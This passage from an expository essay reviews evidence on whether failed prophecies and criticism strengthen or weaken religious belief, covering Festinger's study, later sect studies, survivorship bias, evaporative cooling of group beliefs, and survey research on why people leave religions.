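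By that standard, the belief did not last, at least in public. Gulyas has a point about the broader belief, which clearly survived. But it is hard to establish that it deepened, because nobody measured it before or after. Charles Laughead had lost his job once for promoting such ideas before he met Martin, so he was already strongly committed.

The rest of the group dispersed within weeks. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outside pressure, because Martin had fled the area for fear of being put in a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. The researchers thought the movement might otherwise have grown. No one can rule that out, but a sceptical article in Discover finds little evidence that anyone except Martin believed for more than a few days.

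Defenders of dissonance theory can accept much of this. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied to a New Yorker article that questioned the theory. They argue that thousands of later experiments support the theory, and that it never implied that refutation always strengthens belief or that the effect lasts forever. They do not discuss Kelly's documents. They are right that the theory doesn't imply a permanent effect, but the book called the believers' faith "lasting" and used the case to help explain a religion that has survived for two thousand years. As evidence that refutation can strengthen belief, they cite Batson's experiment on Presbyterian girls, which had no comparison group either.

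*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticizes scholars for judging Festinger's study only by whether failed prophecies lead to recruiting. The criticism is reasonable, because people could also relieve dissonance by reinterpreting the prophecy, as Martin did. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong contributor jokes that Kelly's critique defeats itself because, if Kelly is right, the psychologists made a dramatic prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned to spread their theory, as they expected the cult to do.

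### Believers in fallout shelters

A few years after the book appeared, Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a group of Pentecostal Christians who expected a nuclear war. On 4 July, about 135 of them went into underground shelters linked by an intercom, and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet, whom the researchers called Mrs Shepard, told them to come out. She asked the congregation whether they had had victory, and they replied, "Yes, praise the Lord!" The group reread her recorded prophecies, found that none had predicted an imminent attack, and decided that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world.

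Hardyck and Braden found that the members did not try to win converts after the prophecy failed, although they had plenty of chances. Kelly cites the study as a case where failure led to neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. He is right about the recruiting, but other accounts of the study contradict him about conviction. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that follow-up interviews indicated the members remained firm in their beliefs and may even have become surer. People who have just spent six weeks underground together may exaggerate their confidence, especially in front of each other. The interviews also can't show how sure the members would have been without the failure. Still, this group is a better example of belief surviving a failed prophecy than Martin's.

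Balch and colleagues ran their own test with a small Baha'i sect based in Missoula, Montana. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. The researchers joined the sect openly about a month beforehand, sat in the shelters with its members, and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months.

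They judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. Members had gone into debt to build shelters, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. He had written that a religion that could not give the day and hour of the war lacked divine guidance. The sect had also been recruiting energetically for years, so its later recruiting could be compared with its earlier efforts.

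In the main shelter, 5:55 passed almost without comment. Later that evening a large group, including one of the researchers, went out to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the date to 7 May, and then suggested 22 or 23 May. He compared himself to Noah, who according to the Koran had also been wrong before the flood came. He also passed on a report that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at the predicted moment, but most members were sceptical. Some who had seemed firm believers now said they had always had doubts.

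On 16 May, Jensen told his followers to "Teach as you never have before!" and offered them copies of his book to hand out, but nobody took any. About 80 people had come to the sect's feast on the eve of the predicted war. On 16 May, 36 followers came, and by late September attendance had fallen to 11.

In Missoula, belief held up better than attendance. Six months later, the researchers could find only four believers there who had stopped accepting Jensen as the figure promised in the Bible. Many of the others admitted to occasional doubts, and they talked less about Jensen's predictions and more about living by Baha'i principles. But everyone in the Arkansas group left, and only about five people in Colorado and Wyoming stayed. Recruiting had resumed by 1982, mostly because of people who had joined after the failure. In a follow-up study, *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich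 and colleagues (1997) examined how the sect coped with repeated failures.

Balch and his co-authors thought social circumstances explained why these groups reacted so differently. Mrs Shepard could talk to all of her followers over the intercom, and they faced the press together. Jensen had made no plans for keeping in touch, so his followers spent days without an explanation and more than two weeks without a meeting. The difference between Missoula and the other states supports this explanation, because the believers who stayed were those who lived near Jensen and near their friends. But people who had moved across the country to join him were probably more devoted already. The researchers also relied on *When Prophecy Fails* for a third case, in which Martin's quick explanation reportedly kept her followers' spirits up. If Kelly is right, that group did not keep its faith for long either.

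### Jehovah's Witnesses and Lubavitchers

The Jehovah's Witnesses are the best-known example of a religion that has survived several failed prophecies. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that the Witnesses' efforts to win converts declined after their predictions failed, and Richard Singelenberg found in 1989 that disappointment over the failed 1975 date had harmed recruiting in the Netherlands. The failures do not seem to have made members more eager to spread the message.

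*How Prophecy Succeeds* argues that Jehovah's Witnesses changed their dates mainly because they revised their understanding of biblical chronology, and that they use prophecy more to find a divine plan in history than to predict the future. A Witness with this outlook might not regard a failed date as evidence against her religion. But it is hard to tell whether the dates changed because of the revised chronology or because the predictions failed, since an organisation whose date has just passed has a strong reason to check its chronology again.

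Many members of Lubavitch, a movement within Hasidic Judaism, believed that their leader, Menachem Schneerson, was the Messiah. He died without revealing himself to be the Messiah, though some believe he is not really dead. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* reports that members found explanations for his death and continued their missionary work at the same high level as before. Their steady missionary work contradicts the prediction that recruiting increases after a prophecy fails, but it also counts against the idea that a failed prophecy always damages a movement.

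### Whether groups usually survive

Melton argued that outsiders misunderstand failed prophecies because they think a movement depends on its predictions. Members also have wider beliefs and a circle of friends, which give them reasons to stay and ways to explain the disappointment. He identified two common responses. Members "spiritualize" the prophecy by deciding the event took place invisibly, and they reaffirm their faith by gathering to pray, sing and encourage each other.

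The Millerites did both. After Jesus failed to return on 22 October 1844, a farmer called Hiram Edson led other disappointed believers in prayer in his barn. On his way to comfort others, he concluded that Jesus had been due to enter the innermost room of the heavenly sanctuary that day, not to leave the sanctuary. The Seventh-day Adventists, who now have millions of members, adopted Edson's idea as part of their teaching. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845.

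Another of Melton's examples is Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, at age 64, that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no baby came and she soon died. A follower said God had taken the child straight from the womb to heaven, and Melton says most of her supporters stayed. The same follower then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when that prediction failed too.

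Melton concluded that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". In an influential 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying too heavily on Martin's group, but agreed that many groups survive. Kelly disputes this in another paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). He argues that the research suffers from survivorship bias because it covers only groups that lasted long enough for researchers to notice them.

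This bias can be large. Suppose that 100 groups make a prediction that fails, and 80 of them break up within a few months. A scholar who looks for examples years later finds all 20 surviving groups, because they have buildings and newsletters, but only five of the groups that broke up. She would report that 20 out of 25 groups survived, or 80 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent.

Kelly also found mistakes in the cases themselves. Of the five groups that he says Melton presented as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson counted the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although his own source said it no longer existed. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly concludes that, even in the published case studies, the most common outcome is that the group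 ends.

According to Kelly, the groups that do best base their prophecies on an authority that many other people accept, such as the Bible, instead of a leader's private revelations. The Millerites fit this pattern, since Edson could conclude that they had misread a book they still trusted. Martin's followers, by contrast, had only her word for the flood. Jensen mixed the Bible and Baha'i scripture with his own claims to be a figure in biblical prophecy. When his prediction failed, the followers who stayed turned towards the older Baha'i teachings.

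Even if a high proportion of groups break up after a failed prophecy, the failure may not be the cause. Small religious movements often break up anyway, and flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months. If 80 out of 100 groups disappear within a year of a failed prophecy, but 70 out of 100 similar groups that made no predictions also disappear within a year, the failure accounts for only ten of the 80. To measure the effect, researchers would need to list groups before their predicted dates arrive and compare them with similar groups that name no date.

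A movement can last while its members come and go. It can also collapse when its leader goes into hiding or its members quarrel, even if every member is privately as sure as before.

### When the doubters leave

When doubters leave a group, it can become more convinced on average even if none of its members does. In his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compares this to the way a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape and leave the slower ones behind.

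Suppose a sect has ten members. Four of them rate their confidence in its doctrine at 95 out of 100, three at 80 and three at 50, so the average is 77. A prophecy fails, and the three least confident members leave. If nobody changes their mind, the average among the remaining seven is about 89.

The average can rise even if the failure weakens everyone's belief. If each member loses five points before the doubters leave, the remaining seven have ratings of 90 or 75, and their average is about 84. A researcher who surveyed the sect before and after would see a rise of about seven points, although all ten people had become less sure. To measure how their beliefs changed, she would have to track the same people, including those who left.

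Anyone who watched Jensen's sect only at its feasts could have wrongly concluded that its members' beliefs had grown stronger. The people who came on 16 May were almost all core members, so they probably had stronger beliefs on average than the larger crowd in April, which had included friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen's teachings. But the researchers saw no enthusiasm at the May meeting, and they learned about the defections because they kept contacting people who had stopped coming.

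Festinger's two accounts of Martin's group differ in a similar way. *When Prophecy Fails* says that of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, only eight were heavily committed, seven were somewhat doubtful, and 18 could hardly be called members. It also describes people who walked out before the last deadline passed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages. Someone who read only the second book wouldn't know how many doubters there had been, and would find the believers' reaction to the failure more impressive than it was.

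According to the LessWrong discussion of Kelly's work, Yudkowsky's essay relies on *When Prophecy Fails*. The essay therefore needs a better historical example, but its arithmetic is correct regardless of what happened in Martin's group. The departures might also harden the remaining members' own beliefs later, because they no longer hear from the people most willing to voice doubts. To test this, researchers would have to compare the remaining members' confidence just after the doubters left with their confidence some months later, and with that of similar believers whose doubtful friends had stayed.

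## What people who left their religion say about arguments

If criticism mainly hardened belief, arguments should rarely play a part when people leave their religion. Experiments are a poor way to test this, because most last less than an hour and few people give up a religion that quickly. Researchers have instead asked people why they left. The most common answer is that they stopped believing what their religion taught, but far fewer people mention a particular argument or discovery.

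### Reasons people give in surveys

*Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a May 2025 survey of 8,937 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of these, 2,277 had grown up in a religion they no longer identified with. Pew asked them how important each of 12 possible reasons for leaving was, from "not at all" to "extremely" important.

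PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, surveyed more than 5,600 Americans in late 2023. Its report, *Religious Change in America* (2024), gives reasons for leaving only among people who left a religion and now have none. This group makes up 18 percent of Americans, which would be about 1,000 people in the survey.

The table shows the percentage of leavers who gave each reason. The second column adds up rounded figures from Alper, Tevington and colleagues' full results, the *2025 Pew Research Center’s American Trends Panel Wave 170 Survey*.

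| Reason for leaving | Pew: extremely or very important | Pew: at least somewhat important | PRRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped believing the teachings | 46 | 68 | 67 |
| Gradually drifted away | 38 | 64 | – |
| Teachings on social and political issues | 34 | 57 | – |
| Scandals involving clergy or leaders | 32 | 54 | 31 (sexual abuse only) |
| Treatment of women | 26 | 45 | – |
| Teachings about or treatment of gay and lesbian people | – | – | 47 |
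| Bad for mental health | – | – | 32 |

The share of people who cite disbelief as a reason for leaving their religion depends on how researchers count and whom they include. In Pew's survey, 46 percent called disbelief very or extremely important, and 68 percent called it at least somewhat important. Among those who now have no religion, 51 percent called it very or extremely important. In PRRI's *Unveiling the Exodus*, which includes people who moved to another religion or denomination, 56 percent gave disbelief as a reason.

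The results also depend on which reasons a survey lists. More than a third of the leavers Pew surveyed rated drifting away as a very or extremely important reason, but PRRI reports no figure for drifting. Someone who drifted away might have chosen disbelief from PRRI's list, or the statement that their family was never very religious, which 41 percent chose.

Disbelief also doesn't show that an argument persuaded someone. A woman may stop believing because she read a book by Dawkins, because her mother died despite her prayers, or because none of her new friends believe. Pew got closer to the cause in an earlier survey by asking people to explain in their own words why they had left. Pew Research Center's *Why America's 'nones' left religion behind* reports that 49 percent of those who had left their religion and now had none mentioned a lack of belief. Some of them named science, logic or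 a lack of evidence, and one wrote, "I'm a scientist now, and I don't believe in miracles."

In 2025, only 3 percent of people who had left their religion wrote that they had learned more about its tenets or history, while 24 percent wrote that they had questioned or stopped believing its teachings. The 3 percent is probably too low, because the question asked for any other important reasons after people had already rated a list of them, and a third left it blank. Still, many of those who left can't have been responding to scholarly criticism, because they were too young. Among everyone in the survey who had changed religion, 46 percent said they did so before they were 18, and 17 percent by the age of 12.

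Believers' behaviour can also cause more doubt than their doctrines do. PsyPost describes research in which hypocrisy and intolerance troubled American college students more than logical inconsistencies in scripture did. The highly religious students were more likely than others to struggle with ideas such as the afterlife, or with the conflict between evolution and creationism. Arguments may therefore matter more to devout people than they do on average.

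### Years of leaving

Researchers call leaving a religion "deconversion." Heinz Streib and his colleagues have studied it for more than 20 years, mainly in Germany and the United States. According to Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion*, they began by interviewing 100 people who had left many kinds of religious groups, and compared leavers with 1,067 people who still belonged to such groups.

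Four stories were common among people who left their religion. Some young people left a restrictive upbringing to make their own decisions. Some adults had converted to a demanding group and later felt deceived by it, sometimes after decades. Others left a mainstream church for a stricter one, and some lifelong seekers moved on to a more liberal one. An argument could play a part in any of these stories, but none is mainly about losing an argument. Many people who left remained religious. Among those who did not join another group, about four in ten kept practising their religion in private.

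Interviews can't establish the order of events, because people may misremember it. Chen and Streib, in *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, used questionnaires from 502 people. An average of eight years after the earlier questionnaire, people reported in another one whether they had left the religion they grew up in. In the earlier questionnaire, those who later reported leaving were already less convinced that their religion's texts and teachings were true, had poorer relationships with other people, and were more open to new experiences. An earlier analysis by Streib and Chen (2024), *Predicting deconversion*, also found that weak belief and poor relationships predicted leaving.

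Intellectual doubt and social distance therefore both seem to appear early, and this research doesn't show that one usually leads to the other. Some people may also have begun leaving before the first questionnaire, since they could report a departure years after it happened. And people who gave scripture a low rating for truth may have heard a criticism of it or may never have found it convincing.

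People in smaller interview studies also gave a mix of reasons for leaving. For *Understanding Deconversion*, Murphy (2026) interviewed 20 former Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain, who had left as intellectual doubts, social experiences and conflicts over identity built up. The process was usually slow and painful. Perez and Vallières (2019) found intellectual, moral and personal reasons in people's accounts, and reported that deconversion was gradual for every participant.

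Fear can further delay the effect of an argument. In *Nonbelief Among Ex-Muslims in the United States* (2024), a collection of coded interview statements, one person recalls being afraid as a child that questioning Islam might lead to trouble or to hell. Someone with that fear could hear a good objection at 12 and not act on it until 25.

Experimenters could easily miss a process like this. Suppose a believer's confidence starts at 80 out of 100 and falls two points each time she meets a new objection. After 15 objections it is at 50, but most experiments are too small to detect the two-point loss from a single objection. Each argument would also seem to her friends, and perhaps to her, to have had no effect.

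### Latter-day Saints and their church's history

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, makes many claims about fairly recent events, so critics have many documents to draw on. Joseph Smith, who founded the church in 1830, said he translated the Book of Mormon from ancient golden plates. Critics argue that the book is a nineteenth-century work. They also object to Smith's marriages to dozens of women and to the church's exclusion of Black men from its priesthood until 1978.

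Former members include this criticism among their reasons for leaving. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024) covered 3,865 people. According to Religion News Service (2024), the three reasons former members cited most were the history of Joseph Smith, the Book of Mormon and race. One of the surveyors doubted that such answers reveal the real causes, and compared them to the reasons people give for a divorce.

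The foundation's recruitment methods may also have favoured people who cite historical reasons. Deseret News reports that the foundation recruited through Facebook advertisements and postcards sent to homes in counties where at least 15 percent of people were Latter-day Saints. A man who left at 17 because church bored him may be less likely to respond than one who spent years reading about Smith's marriages.

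By contrast, half of the former members in an earlier national survey by Jana Riess and Benjamin Knoll had left by age 19, and most had not been fully committed to the church. The survey included 540 former members, according to the B. H. Roberts Foundation. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reports that some former members found these results hard to believe, because the stories they saw most often came from people going through a painful crisis of faith. But committed believers have more to explain when they leave, so they probably tell their stories more often.

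A quarter of the former members in this survey cited behaviour that the church considers sinful as a reason for leaving. This ranked only sixth among their reasons (Religion News Service, 2019), although church members sometimes say that people leave because they want to sin. Riess and Knoll's later research suggests that leaving depends partly on a person's demographic profile (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025).

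If most people who leave their religion were never fully committed to it, their departures are weak evidence against hardening, because Festinger and Batson expected hardening among people who had publicly committed themselves to a belief. Better evidence comes from devout members who left after learning about their church's history, but the surveys don't show how common they are.

Many believers know the same history and stay. The church has published essays on its website about Smith's marriages and the priesthood ban. Richard Bushman, a historian and practising Latter-day Saint, described the marriages and Smith's early treasure hunting in his biography *Rough Stone Rolling* (2005) and remained in the church. According to Pew figures reported by OSV News, 54 percent of Americans who grew up as Latter-day Saints still identify with the religion, though many of them may never have looked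 into its history.

In the 2023 survey, more than 70 percent of current members said they knew that God exists and had no doubts about it, over six times the share among former members. This gap would exist even if historical criticism had never hardened anyone's beliefs, because people who develop doubts are more likely to leave. To test for hardening, researchers would have to compare members who know the history with similar members who don't. They would also have to ask about the church's own claims, since someone can stop believing in the Book of Mormon and still believe in God.

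### Reasons people arrive at later

People who have left a religion may understand their past differently than they did at the time. CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, describes how leaving a group changes how people explain why they left. "I found the evidence unconvincing" also sounds better than "I was lonely" or "I stopped getting up on Sundays". Chen and Streib found that people who had left scored higher afterwards on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. If leaving makes people more intellectual, they may also remember the decision as more intellectual than it was.

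PRRI's figures suggest that stated reasons do change. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of leavers who cited teachings about or treatment of gay and lesbian people rose from 29 to 47 percent. Recent leavers could explain this only if there were a great many of them. Among people under 30 with no religion, 60 percent gave this reason. If everyone who left after 2016 did so at that rate, while earlier leavers stayed at 29 percent, recent leavers would have to make up 58 percent of the total:

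(47 − 29) ÷ (60 − 29) ≈ 0.58.

That seems too many, since the share of Americans who had left their religion and not joined another fell only from 19 to 18 percent. Some people who left before 2016 have probably come to see their reasons differently, although changes in how PRRI ran the survey could also have contributed. People here seem to have moved towards a moral reason, so revising their reasons doesn't always make leavers look more rational.

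Even people who accurately remember leaving their religion may be unable to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the people who shared it. Patheos' *What Deconversion Researchers Do and Do not Know* describes 2019 research in which doubters found both arguments against religion and a community of nonbelievers online. A Latter-day Saint who reads a forum about Joseph Smith may be persuaded by the documents, or may find that she can leave the church and still have friends.

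A more basic problem is that samples of leavers exclude everyone whose belief hardened. Suppose 1,000 devout believers learn about a scandal in their religion's history. Over the next ten years, 150 leave, 250 become surer, and 600 stay as they were. If 120 of the leavers blame the scandal, 80 percent of leavers will cite it in a survey. The figure would be the same if nobody had become surer. Some of the 150 would probably have left even if they had never heard about the scandal.

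Surveys of people who left their religion are evidence that criticism sometimes works, but they can't show how often it backfires. They also can't rule out that some of these people at first became more committed to their beliefs, as Percival thinks possible. An experiment that tested such a believer on the day she met a critic would find a backfire effect, even if she told a pollster five years later that the critic had been right.

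Departures may not last either, even when criticism causes them. *The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) cites four recent studies in which 17 to 27 percent of people who had left religion or become much less religious later returned. The review comes from Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saints own.

### Following believers from before the challenge

A better study would follow believers from before they met the criticism, whether they later stayed or left. It would also need to be large. Cranney and colleagues describe a study that followed about 1,300 young people in Utah and Arizona from 2018, 63 percent of them Latter-day Saints. About 84 percent were religious at the start, and roughly 10 percent of those, or about 110 people, had left their religion within two years. About 20 of them returned in the following two years. The researchers could have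 looked for hardening among all of the roughly 1,090 religious participants, but with so few leavers they would have struggled to compare different reasons for leaving.

Each year, a study of this kind would ask teenagers how sure they were of specific claims about the origin of the Book of Mormon and broader claims such as the existence of God. It would also ask about their friends, their moral disagreements with the church, and any criticism they had come across. If a girl's confidence was already falling before she searched for articles about Joseph Smith, the articles may have given her reasons for a doubt she already had. If it fell only after she read them, while her friendships and moral views stayed the same, the articles would be a more likely cause.

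Randomization would help, because people who look for criticism differ from those who avoid it. The church already teaches teenagers in classes, so it could choose half of them at random to study the difficult parts of its history this year and the other half to study them next year. Researchers could compare the two halves just before the second half had its lessons. But once everyone had taken them, researchers would have no comparison group for measuring effects that take five years to appear. A sympathetic teacher might also prepare students to resist a hostile critic, so the researchers would need to record what happened when the students later met one.
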